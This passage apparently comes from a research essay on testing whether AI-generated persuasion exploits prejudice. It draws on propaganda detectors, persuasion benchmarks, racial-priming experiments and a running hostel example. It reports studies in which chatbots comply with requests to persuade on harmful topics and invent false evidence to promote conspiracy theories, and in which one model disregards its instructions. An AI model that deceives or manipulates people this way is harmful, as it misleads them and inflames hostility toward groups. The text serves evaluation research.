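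Jose and Greenstadt point out that some of these apparent mistakes may be real appeals that the human annotators overlooked. The annotators did overlook many passages on their first reading, so a model with a low score disagreed with their final labels but did not necessarily fail to recognise appeals.

The task also becomes easier if the detector doesn't have to find the exact phrase. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes six classifiers, one for each technique, that decide only whether a sentence contains the technique. Simplifying the task in this way raised the average F1 score from 0.30 to 0.82. That average includes name-calling and emotionally loaded language, which are often recognisable from a single word, so it may overstate how well the classifier for appeals to fear performs.

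More recent results are mixed. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.00 for automatic detection of the fear/prejudice label on three sets of text, which contained 86, 184 and 42 examples of it respectively. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) reports much higher scores for all techniques combined, 0.64 for Gemini Flash 2.5 and 0.50 for Claude Opus.

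Of the two models in *Unmasking Propaganda*, Gemini Flash 2.5 found more propaganda techniques but also raised more false alarms. For every 100 techniques that human annotators had marked, it found about 78 and flagged about 67 others that they had not marked. Claude Opus found 41 and flagged about 23 others. A developer might prefer Gemini to catch as much propaganda as possible, or Claude to avoid suppressing legitimate arguments.

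*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models tend to label text as propaganda when it isn't, and that their labels are hard to reproduce. Most of the models in these tests are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. But some errors occur because the model lacks information, not because it misreads the text, so a better model would still make them.

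### Two errors at the hostel

Suppose a chatbot writes this about the hostel: "Families who have lived on Mill Street for three generations deserve to know who is moving in beside the school. Ask anyone in Northgate how quickly things changed there." The message names no group and accuses nobody, so an AI judge looking for othering could reasonably pass it.

Townspeople may read it differently. If a migrant hostel opened in Northgate last year and rumours about its residents have been going round ever since, readers who dislike migrants can supply the accusation themselves. The judge, which has never heard of Northgate, sees a vague complaint about change. (Political scientists have studied similar messages in experiments on implicit racial appeals.)

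A coded appeal can also target a political party without naming it. "The owner has just moved here from San Francisco" might stir up Republicans' dislike of Democrats, and "the owner drives to rallies in a red cap" might stir up Democrats' dislike of Republicans.

The developer could make the judge flag messages on weaker evidence, but it would then flag innocent messages too. Residents complaining about parties at a student hostel might also write about families, the school and what happened in Northgate. The words would be the same, and only someone who knew what had happened in Northgate could tell which group readers would think of.

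A judge can also make the opposite error and flag a truthful report. Suppose the chatbot writes, "Last year the police recorded ten assaults on Mill Street. Hostel residents committed nine of them." If the police records show this, it is relevant to whether the hostel is safe, including for its other residents. But the message separates the hostel's residents from the rest of the street and attributes violence to them, so a judge applying the definition of othering could flag it.

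The part of the definition about scapegoating applies only to unfair blame, and the judge would have to know more than the message contains to decide whether the blame is fair. The same message could be written in very different circumstances. If forty young men live in the hostel and a dozen pensioners live on the rest of the street, differences in age and number could explain most of the gap. If the residents of a similar hostel across town committed no assaults, the figures would be much more worrying.

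The same difficulty arises with political parties. "Republican councillors twice voted against sprinklers for the hostel" attributes something bad to a party, as would the same sentence about Democrats. Either version could be true, and could be the most important thing for the town to know about a fire risk.

Da San Martino and colleagues chose only techniques that annotators could judge without consulting outside sources, so they left out "card stacking", the selective presentation of facts. This made the annotation manageable, but a chatbot can exploit prejudice by selecting facts, and a detector that relies on their labels would not cover this tactic.

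Checking the facts would help the judge assess the assault figures, and background on Northgate would help it assess the coded message. But neither would show whether the messages changed anyone's views more than the evidence warrants.

### Whether a model is willing to try

Some benchmarks record whether a model will write a persuasive message, without examining the wording. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these, the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, developed at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. It instructs a model to persuade someone of a given statement and counts how often the model tries. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism.

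The researchers had noticed that leading models almost always refused to help with a serious crime, but many complied when asked to persuade someone else to commit one. According to Akbulut and colleagues, PersuSafety, another benchmark from 2025, tests whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks and how external pressures affect their willingness to do them.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported results for three newer models. On topics that almost anyone would consider harmful, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%.

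How often Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion depended heavily on the reasoning setting and the prompt. It did so about 90% of the time when the setting gave it little time to reason, and about 25% of the time when it had more. The standard prompt told the model that it was in a research study and should persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those sentences, the rate was 75%.

These figures are useful to a developer because a message that a model refuses to write can't persuade anyone. They don't show how a message works, because the benchmark counts clumsy and skilful attempts equally and doesn't distinguish attempts that rely on evidence from those that rely on contempt for a group.

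It would also reveal little about the hostel. Whether to close a hostel is an ordinary political dispute, and the models FAR.AI tested in August 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, tried to persuade on almost all controversial topics. A model that based its argument on the hostel's accounts and a model that called the residents vermin would both count as having tried.

Google and FAR.AI disagree about whether Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation as well as more willing to attempt it. Google reported that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier versions but that it had seen no evidence of this making it more effective. Kowal and colleagues reply that the odds of people changing sides were on average more than double those with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that Google had tested too few people to establish a difference. They think the model probably was more effective.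 Their criticism of the sample size is fair, but such uncertain estimates don't give their own conclusion much support either.

Kowal and colleagues say it would be unethical to test on people whether a model can persuade them of the most dangerous ideas. Language models might be a substitute if they could play the part of readers. Antelmi and colleagues asked six small models to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. Human annotators had labelled half the tweets as using name-calling, slogans, loaded language, or appeals to fear or prejudice. The models played a typical social media user, a left-leaning user or a right-leaning one.

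| Part the model played | Tweets with a technique | Tweets without |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Left-leaning user | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.4 | 3.4 |

When the models played a right-leaning user, loaded language and appeals to fear or prejudice raised endorsement the most. The baseline was a typical user's ratings of tweets with no technique. The gap between left and right was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with news articles.

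These ratings do not show that right-wing people are more easily moved by prejudice. The tweets that used a technique were not the same as those that didn't, so the models may have been responding to the opinions in them rather than to the techniques. Antelmi and colleagues also stress that their ratings do not measure changes in belief. If a model played a townsperson who disliked migrants, its answer would reflect what it had learned to associate with such people, so an experimenter would still have to ask the townspeople to find out how the hostel message affected them.

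## Does a larger effect on prejudiced people show exploitation?

An experimenter who does ask the townspeople can first measure how much each of them dislikes migrants. If the hostel message then moves people who dislike migrants further than people who don't, this could mean that it exploits their prejudice, but political scientists still disagree about what such a difference shows. They have made this kind of comparison since the 1990s, mainly to study news stories and campaign advertisements.

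### Measuring the interaction

The experimenter first measures prejudice, for instance by asking people how warmly they feel towards several groups, including migrants. Chance then decides who reads the message and who reads something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates their support for closing the hostel from 0 to 100, and the experimenter finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit this equation:

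opinion = a + b(message) + c(prejudice) + d(message × prejudice)

Here "message" is 1 for people who read the message and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that prejudice runs from 0, for people with no dislike of migrants, to 1, for those who dislike them most, and that the results look like this:

| Readers | Support without the message | Support with the message | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
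| Prejudice of 0 | 30 | 36 | 6 |
| Prejudice of 1 | 60 | 82 | 22 |

Support for closure among unprejudiced people who didn't read the message is 30 (a). The message raises support among unprejudiced people by 6 points (b). Without the message, support is 30 points higher among the most prejudiced people than among the unprejudiced (c). The message raises support among the most prejudiced by 22 points, which is 16 more than among the unprejudiced, and this difference is the interaction (d). Someone halfway up the prejudice scale would move 14 points, which is 6 plus half of 16.

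The test depends on d. A large c shows only that people who dislike migrants wanted the hostel closed anyway, which an ordinary poll could have found.

There is a good case for the test. If a message persuades because it is clear and confident, it should persuade readers whatever they feel about migrants, so those qualities should mostly raise b. The test can also detect coded appeals. An AI judge might pass the message about Northgate, but if the message works by reminding people of rumours about migrants, it should still move people who dislike migrants further. The test can also provide evidence against a critic's claim. If a message moves everyone by 14 points, a critic who says it works through dislike of migrants has to explain why people without that dislike moved just as far.

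The same reasoning applies to hostility between parties. If news of the hostel owner's political donations works by stirring up that hostility, it should have more effect on people who detest the party that received the money than on people who merely disagree with it.

The equation assumes that the effect rises or falls steadily with prejudice, so it could miss a peak in the middle of the scale. The justification-suppression model would predict such a peak if the most prejudiced people no longer hide their views.

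### Nazi radio

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, applied this test to a whole country. They could not randomly assign Germans to hear propaganda, so they used differences in radio reception as a natural experiment, in which circumstances expose otherwise similar people to different things. They calculated signal strength in each place from the transmitters' location and power and the terrain. Broadcasters had put transmitters near big cities, so the researchers adjusted for population, region, economic conditions and earlier voting.

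From 1929 until January 1933, political radio programmes favoured the democratic government, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where reception was good. After Hitler became chancellor and took over the radio, support grew faster in those places. The researchers estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. If places with good reception had only been more or less inclined towards the Nazis than other places, the effect would not have changed direction when the programmes did.

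To measure prejudice that existed before the broadcasts, Adena and colleagues recorded whether the inhabitants of cities with a Jewish settlement had attacked Jews during the Black Death, six centuries earlier. Earlier research had linked these pogroms to antisemitism in the same cities in the twentieth century. As an alternative measure, they used the 1924 vote for the National Socialist Freedom Party, an antisemitic party that ran in elections while the Nazi party was banned.

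They then compared these measures with what people did under the dictatorship. The outcomes were the number of Jews deported before 1942, a period when most deportations followed denunciations by local people, and the number of antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Across all cities, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

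These averages combined opposite effects. In cities that had a medieval pogrom, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times as large as in the average city. In cities where Jews had lived but there had been no pogrom, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. The effect of radio varied similarly with the 1924 vote, but it did not reverse. The researchers found no clear interaction with either measure for attacks on synagogues in November 1938, perhaps because the party organised those attacks itself.

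The reversal helps to explain how the propaganda worked. If broadcasts had only signalled that nobody would punish antisemitic acts, much as a public reason gives social cover, they would not have reduced denunciations anywhere. Adena and colleagues conclude that radio also changed minds, in both directions. They suggest that listeners who knew the claims about Jews were false came to think worse of the regime, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

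This is about as close as the test comes to showing exploitation. The story of a Jewish conspiracy against Germany was false, so the broadcasts contained no real evidence for it, and any increase in hostility was unwarranted. The interaction suggests that existing prejudice was part of the reason for the increase. The hostel message, by contrast, contains accurate and relevant figures, so some change in opinion is justified, and the interaction alone can't show how much.

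Even the German result is open to other readings. The researchers compared places rather than people, so they can't show that the radio persuaded a city's antisemitic residents in particular. Prejudice was also not the only trait that mattered, since propaganda was about twice as effective in places where landholding had been unusually unequal in 1895. Adena and colleagues attribute this to inequality, which they say made people anxious in hard times and easier to persuade. A history of pogroms might likewise be associated with something other than antisemitism. However, the researchers found no relation between signal strength in the 1930s and either crime before 1920 or attacks on Jews in the 1920s, before political broadcasting began. Only one of 20 tests for an interaction with medieval pogroms came close to significance.

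### The dispute over racial priming

American researchers have mostly used the test to study attitudes towards Black Americans. They call a positive interaction racial priming, meaning that a cue in a message increases the influence of people's existing racial attitudes on their opinions. In *The Race Card* (2001), the political scientist Tali Mendelberg argued that implicit cues do this more effectively than explicit ones. Implicit cues evoke race without mentioning it in words, for instance by showing a Black welfare recipient or referring to the "inner city". On her theory, white voters who believe in equality reject an explicit appeal because they recognise it as racist, but an implicit one can influence them without their noticing.

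*Racial Priming Revived* (Mendelberg, 2008) describes one of the strongest results for the theory. During the 2000 election, Valentino, Hutchings and White showed people an invented advertisement in which George W. Bush promised to cut wasteful government spending. The script never mentioned race, but the pictures varied. Among people who saw no advertisement, racial resentment (roughly, the view that Black Americans ask for special favours) had no significant effect on which candidate they preferred. Among those who saw the script with pictures of Black people as undeserving recipients, racial resentment had a 62-point effect. This version did not increase the influence of nonracial attitudes, which suggests that the pictures did not simply make people think harder about politics in general.

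The study had 346 participants in six conditions, fewer than 60 in each on average, so the 62-point figure is a rough estimate. But Hurwitz and Peffley found a similar pattern in a national telephone survey of 290 white adults. They asked respondents whether the government should spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on fighting poverty. Racial attitudes influenced the answers only when the question called the criminals "inner-city".

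An interaction can also appear because prejudiced people resist a message. Mendelberg describes an experiment by Ismail White in which people read an article about a politician who opposed the Iraq war because it took money from programmes for the poor. Among white readers, the article made feelings about Black people influence opinions of the war more, even though the politician wanted more help for the poor. So a tester has to check the direction of the interaction, because a message does not exploit prejudice that makes people resist it.

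*The “Race Card” Revisited* (Huber and Lapinski, 2006) tested the theory on a much larger scale, with two randomised experiments and over 6,300 respondents. The advertisements attacked welfare. The implicit version showed a Black woman on welfare, and the explicit version added words criticising Black recipients. The study found that people tended to reject explicit appeals, but implicit appeals were no better than explicit ones at priming racial resentment.

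Mendelberg replied that many participants had probably never seen the study's advertisements, which Huber and Lapinski delivered through internet-connected televisions. In an earlier study using the same procedure, technical problems kept 4,614 of 7,464 people from receiving an advertisement. If the same proportion missed the advertisements here, a real interaction of 16 points would have appeared as about 6. This is a serious possibility, but Mendelberg inferred it from the earlier study and had no count for this one.

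Mendelberg also objects that Huber and Lapinski asked about racial attitudes just before showing the advertisement. Their questions may have brought race to mind for everyone, including the control group, leaving the advertisement with little to add. She recommends measuring prejudice well in advance. Huber and Lapinski knew of the risk but worried that an advertisement might change people's answers if they asked afterwards. A study in Mendelberg's own review supports their worry. In it, Gilliam and Iyengar found that news stories with racial cues increased racial resentment.

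Mendelberg also compared the null result with 17 other studies that had found racial effects. Those studies used many different methods, so chance is unlikely to explain all their results. But ten had fewer than 300 participants, and interactions are hard to estimate in small samples. The largest, Gilliam and Iyengar's, had 2,331 participants, but its main results concern average opinions about crime rather than a larger effect on prejudiced people. The 17 studies are better evidence that racial cues affect opinion than that the cues affect prejudiced people most.

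By 2018, the distinction between implicit and explicit appeals seemed to matter less. In *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric*, Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek report four nationally representative experiments in which racial attitudes had a large and stable influence on opinion whether a message was implicit or explicit. Many people recognised racially hostile content but were no longer angered by it. *Evolution of Experiments on Racial Priming* (2021) also warns that existing theories may no longer explain how racist messages work.

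If prejudice has a large and stable influence, c is large and d is small. A small interaction therefore doesn't show that a message isn't exploiting prejudice. If the local paper has run angry stories about "the migrant hostel" all year, people in the control group will already be thinking about migrants when they give their opinions. A chatbot's message could rely on hostility to migrants and still add little to the influence that hostility already has.

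### Information that moves everyone alike

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, drew on 23 survey experiments and found that they usually don't show large interactions, which should be common if people's loyalties strongly shaped how they responded to arguments. Supporters and opponents of a policy, Democrats and Republicans, and young and old people all moved a little in the direction of the information they received, and by about the same amount. An argument for immigration slightly raised support among both supporters and opponents, and an argument against it lowered support in both groups.

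He describes the groups as parallel lines on a graph. The lines start at different heights (a large c) but have the same slope (a d near zero). He argues that earlier evidence that opposing facts made people more entrenched came from weak research designs. The experiments he reanalysed and repeated include Brader and colleagues' study of immigration news.

This counts against the assumption that prejudiced people can't learn from evidence, and it gives the interaction test a useful baseline. If ordinary information moves different groups by similar amounts, a large difference suggests that a message contains something besides information, or that the groups understand it differently. But most of Coppock's comparisons are between parties, age groups, or people with different views on a policy, which don't directly measure prejudice. A Republican may like migrants more than a Democrat does,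 for example. His conclusion also doesn't cover group cues, which tell people where a group stands on an issue, because he treats them as distinct from persuasive information.

*Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared endorsements with facts and arguments about protective behaviour in ten experiments with 85,191 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the facts and arguments had any effect, they moved Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts. Endorsements from leaders, experts or celebrities were less reliable. Some divided people by party, depending on how each party regarded the endorser, some were counterproductive, and others had no effect.

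A divided response to an endorsement can come from prejudice or from reasonable judgment. Suppose a chatbot tells the town that its Democratic mayor wants the hostel closed, and support for closing it rises among Democrats and falls among Republicans. Some Republicans may be reacting to a party they detest, while others may sensibly distrust the endorsement because they have found the mayor wrong about housing before. The same could happen in reverse with a Republican mayor.

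The tone of a message can also matter. *The Fairest Test* describes experiments in which a language model wrote counterarguments on the political issue each participant cared about most. Mild counterarguments made people less certain of their views, while vitriolic ones made people hold their views more strongly.

Hostile wording could therefore create an interaction by pushing some readers towards the opposite view. Suppose a tirade against migrants moves people who dislike them 6 points towards closing the hostel, and moves everyone else 10 points in the other direction. The interaction is 16 points, the same as for the message in the first table. But that message moved prejudiced readers 22 points, and the tirade moved them only 6. An experimenter has to report the effect on each group as well as the difference between the two effects.

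### Equal evidence, unequal shifts

A message that contains nothing but evidence can still move some readers much further than others, even if all of them reason perfectly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, explains why:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the claim is that the hostel has made its street more dangerous, and the chatbot cites a police report that would be three times as probable if it had. The likelihood ratio is 3. This is what the report should do to three readers who start with different beliefs:

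| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Shift in percentage points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 3 to 19 | 14% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 6 | 1.1 |

If people who dislike migrants start at 50% and everyone else starts at 5%, the report moves the first group about 16 points more than the second. This is the same as the interaction in the first table, although nobody has overreacted. If the groups start at 90% and 50% instead, the report moves the first group about 19 points less than the second. The interaction can therefore be positive or negative depending only on where people start.

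Prejudice may well explain why someone started at 50% rather than 5%. If so, it affected their belief before the chatbot said anything. The report then moved them exactly as far as it should have, so it did not exploit their prejudice in the sense defined earlier.

Measuring the change in log-odds, as in the last column of the table, removes this difference. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so multiplying anyone's odds by 3 adds 1.1 to their log-odds, wherever they started. An experimenter can ask people how probable the claim is before and after the message, convert the answers to log-odds, and estimate the interaction on that scale. If everyone gives the evidence the same weight, the interaction will be zero.

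This is compatible with Coppock's finding that groups move by similar numbers of points, because weak evidence moves people by similar amounts if they start anywhere near the middle of the scale. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would move people from 30% to 34%, from 50% to just under 55%, or from 70% to 74%.

Converting probabilities to log-odds magnifies small differences near the ends of the scale. A change from 1% to 2% adds 0.7 to the log-odds, while a change from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04, so a careless answer near either end can look like a strong reaction. Answers of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds. The method also requires a claim that could be true or false. Most persuasion experiments instead ask how far people agree with a policy, and a rating of 70 for closing the hostel is not a 70% probability.

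People can also agree on the facts and disagree about what to do. Two readers might both conclude that there is a 14% chance the hostel has made the street more dangerous. One thinks this risk is too small to justify making forty people homeless. The other doesn't care what happens to migrants and wants the hostel closed. Their beliefs moved equally, but only one changed their mind about the policy. Prejudice affected the result through the second reader's values, so measuring the log-odds of the factual claim would not detect it.

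The result is also ambiguous if prejudiced people read the evidence differently. Someone who dislikes migrants might treat the police report as having a likelihood ratio of 9, and so move from 50% to 90% instead of 75%. The interaction would then remain after the conversion. They may be searching their memory selectively, as Kunda described, or they may trust the police more than other readers do, for reasons unrelated to migrants. A reader who thinks that officers watch the hostel more closely than other buildings would have reason to give the report less weight.

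Even if prejudice does explain the difference, the interaction does not show which readers are making the mistake. Suppose that the correct likelihood ratio is 3:

| Ratio that unprejudiced readers use | Ratio that prejudiced readers use | Interaction in log-odds | Who misjudges the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.1 | Prejudiced readers overreact |
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 | Unprejudiced readers ignore the report |

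In the second case, people who like migrants may be so reluctant to think badly of them that they dismiss a relevant report, while people who dislike migrants give it the weight it deserves. Only the first case fits the definition of exploiting prejudice. The interaction is the same in both cases because it measures only the difference between the two groups, while the definition depends on how readers' responses compare with the strength of the evidence. An experimenter would need an independent estimate of that strength to tell the cases apart.

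### AI experiments that measured prejudice first

A few recent AI experiments have measured prejudice or partisan hostility before a conversation. The clearest example, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, tested whether talking with AI could reduce prejudice. Its 1,224 American participants each believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. In January 2025, they rated from 0 to 100 how favourably they saw Jews and other groups. Some then talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk their theory with facts, while others talked with it about working from home. A third group read only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

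The debunking conversation reduced belief in the theory by 13 points compared with the conversation about work. It was somewhat less effective among people who saw Jews least favourably. Prejudice may have made them resist the facts, but a difference in starting beliefs could also have contributed. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 against a claim would lower one person's belief from 75% to 50%, but another's only from 95% to 86%.

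Rabb and colleagues found the opposite interaction for feelings towards Jews. Across all participants, the debunking conversation made no detectable difference. Among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, it raised favourability by 7 points compared with the conversation about work. The debunking conversation had its largest effect on the feelings of these participants, the most prejudiced in the study, because it reduced their prejudice. A larger effect on prejudiced people is therefore not enough to show exploitation.

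*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, by DiGiuseppe and Robison, measured hostility between parties by asking participants three questions before the conversation, including whether they would want to stop seeing a friend who turned out to support the other party. The strongest warning of bias included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the other party. Democrats saw him with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi.

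If dislike of the other party explained why these warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, the warnings should have had the most effect on the most hostile partisans. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant interaction with hostility and no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. This fits the idea that people were discounting a source they thought unreliable. But people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, which the researchers take as a sign of motivated reasoning. The interaction measures how the warning's effect varied with hostility, not whether the chatbot's arguments worked better or worse on hostile partisans.

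*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a broader search for traits that make people more or less receptive to AI persuasion. The researchers chose the traits in advance and tested them on 1,523 people whose answers they had kept out of their exploratory analysis. No interaction remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The new sample also pointed in the opposite direction from the pilot on whether people respond differently when a model argues against their own party. An interaction found in one sample may therefore easily fail to appear in the next.

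Other experiments have tested whether AI can reduce hostility. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured whether Democrats and Republicans felt warmer towards the other party after talking for ten minutes with a chatbot that represented it.

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) came closer to testing a divisive message. In the study, 658 white Americans who were not of Latin American descent talked with GPT-4o about Latin American immigrants. Some versions of the chatbot stressed a shared American identity, either alone or alongside a Latin American one. Another stressed cultural boundaries between immigrants and other Americans, to test whether AI could deepen social divisions. Conversations about a shared identity made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, but had no significant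 direct effect on behaviour.

These effects were largely similar whatever people's political orientation, openness to experience or need for certainty. Jeboda and colleagues tested only those traits as moderators, not dislike of immigrants. None of the AI experiments described here tested whether a message hostile to a group had more effect on people who already disliked that group.

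## Does the argument still work when its group or its evidence is changed?

Although experimenters cannot randomly assign people's dislike of migrants, they can randomly assign versions of a message that differ in one part and see whether its effect changes. In a group swap, they change only the group that the message names, as in the migrant and student versions of the hostel message. They can also keep the group the same and weaken, remove or correct the evidence. An argument that works through its evidence should keep its effect when the group changes and lose it when the evidence gets worse, whereas one that works through prejudice should do the opposite.

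### Free speech for some targets

People sometimes defend an unpopular act by appealing to a popular principle. *Freedom of Racist Speech* (White and Crandall, 2017) reported eight studies that tested whether Americans used free speech this way. The studies began a few days after a video showed University of Oklahoma fraternity members singing a racist song. The more prejudice people expressed against Black Americans, the more they agreed that punishing the students violated free speech (a correlation of 0.47). But prejudiced people might simply value free speech more than others do, so White and Crandall ran a group swap.

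In one study, 251 people read about a man whose employer had fired him for a Facebook post about protests against police violence. Half read that he had called the protesters "looters and thugs" and blamed Black people for racial tension. The rest read that he had called the police "racists and pigs" and blamed the police for the tension. Everyone then rated whether the firing violated his right to free speech.

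Each standard deviation of prejudice raised agreement by 0.93 points when the post attacked Black people, but prejudice made no detectable difference when the post attacked the police. The pattern was the same whether the researchers measured prejudice by people's beliefs about Black Americans or by their warmth towards them.

The police are an awkward comparison, because people who dislike Black Americans may also be unusually fond of the police. In the last study, with 348 people, an employee insulted either Black customers or his own bosses and coworkers in the same words, such as "lazy" and "too loud". Prejudice again predicted support for free speech more strongly when the targets were Black (0.97 points against 0.31). The link was still present when the targets were not Black, though White and Crandall sometimes describe it as absent.

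A principle is supposed to apply whoever benefits from it, so using one selectively suggests a pretext. If people support free speech more when they dislike the insulted group, and nothing else relevant has changed, then something other than free speech is affecting their judgment. Hostility may not be the only influence. White and Crandall found that prejudiced people felt less free to express themselves after reading about the man who insulted Black customers, and that this feeling was linked to their defence of him. But the feeling accounted for only about a tenth of the relationship between prejudice and support for free speech.

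Less prejudiced people were selective too. White and Crandall had not predicted this, and they remark that highly prejudiced people "do not have a monopoly on motivated reasoning". In the study of the police, people of average prejudice or below saw a clearer violation of free speech when the man had insulted the police than when he had insulted Black people. Only people well above average in prejudice showed the opposite pattern.

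They also point out that the choice of comparison affects who appears to apply the principle inconsistently. If the comparison is a mild remark that nearly everyone would defend, unprejudiced people will seem to stop defending free speech when the remark is racist. If it is something much more offensive than the racist remark, prejudiced people will seem to defend free speech only when the remark is racist. A swap can show that a group treats two cases differently, but not which verdict they reached on principle.

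The studies can't show that any particular person was inconsistent, because each participant judged only one case. Asking everyone about both cases would solve that problem, but people might then adjust their second answer to match their first. The studies also measured which principles people endorsed, not how much an argument changed their views. An equivalent test of a chatbot would have it make the same free-speech argument on behalf of different speakers and compare how many people each version persuaded.

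### When the group makes a relevant difference

Sometimes people have a good reason to judge two groups differently. An employer might fairly treat insults to coworkers as more damaging than insults to customers, because coworkers have to keep working with the person who insulted them. Someone who believes in free speech could therefore defend the man who insulted customers but accept the firing of the man who insulted his coworkers. But prejudiced and unprejudiced people could both use that reason, so it doesn't explain why they distinguished between the cases differently.

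Readers who assume that students leave the hostel in June have a reason to expect a smaller bill. An experimenter can deal with this by stating in both versions that the residents stay all year. If the gap between the versions then falls from 8 points to 3, most of the original gap probably came from assumptions about the length of stay. The remaining 3 points might come from dislike, or from another assumption the experimenter missed, such as one about the residents' ages.

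The experimenter can also reverse the supposed reason by saying that the migrants leave in June and the students stay all year. Readers who care about the cost should now be more willing to close the student hostel. If they still prefer to close the migrant hostel, the length of stay did not decide their preference.

Group differences also matter less when readers have direct evidence about the people concerned. Someone who knows nothing about a hostel might reasonably consult crime figures for young men in general, but those figures should have little influence once they have read the hostel's complete safety record for the past five years. A gap in persuasiveness that remains when both versions contain the same detailed record is therefore more suspicious than a gap between two vague messages.

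Swapping political parties raises the same questions. Suppose a chatbot argues that a councillor should resign for hiding a $5,000 gift from a builder, and calls the councillor a Republican in one version and a Democrat in the other. Readers who demand a resignation only from the party they dislike seem to be using the rule about gifts as a pretext. But if one party's councillors had just won an election by promising to ban such gifts, supporters of either party could reasonably add a charge of hypocrisy against a councillor from that party.

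### Limiting a chatbot to the truth

Changing the evidence is a different test, which researchers have tried on conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and rated 91% of them false.

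The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The researchers counted a claim as false if the fact-checking system scored it below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
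| Standard, allowed to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model could lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Telling it to be accurate cut its success at promoting them by roughly two-thirds and left debunking almost unchanged. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the versions, and those who talked with the accurate version were about ten years younger on average, but the difference in promotion is large.

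Part of the fall in persuasive effect occurred because the model didn't always follow its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory truthfully, it didn't make the case, and it often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did comply, its effect was about 64% of the standard version's. These figures imply that somewhat more than half of the overall fall came from weaker persuasion when it complied, and the rest from its failure to promote the theory.

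The fourth experiment suggests that the listeners were not good at telling truth from falsehood. It used newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with claims that were 82% false, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 23.2 points with claims that were 41% false. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. In the first experiment, people had also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's.

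The accuracy rule worked by limiting what the model could say. Most of the theories were false, so a model restricted to true claims had less material to support them, which made its case for them weaker. The weaker cases persuaded less, which gives the information account some support, but people showed little ability to detect false claims during the conversation.

### What corrections show

After the conversations that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have misled them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the first AI's false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below.

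If people had used the false claims as a pretext, many would probably have kept their new belief and found another reason for it. The result therefore suggests that most participants held their new beliefs because of what the chatbot told them.

But this was an easy test of the correction, because the researchers had chosen undecided participants, few of whom would have had a strong wish to believe. Participants rated their belief again immediately after the correction, so we don't know whether the old belief returned later. The correction also included a debunking conversation as well as a retraction, and debunking alone had lowered belief by about 12 points in people who had heard no falsehoods. Learning that an AI has deceived you is also a reason to distrust everything it said, including the parts that were true.

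In the hostel example, an experimenter would have to tell readers the true annual cost, then ask whether they believe it and whether they still want the hostel closed. If readers who dislike migrants accept the new figure but still want the hostel closed more often than other readers do, the cost was probably a pretext for many of them, unless they had some other good reason.

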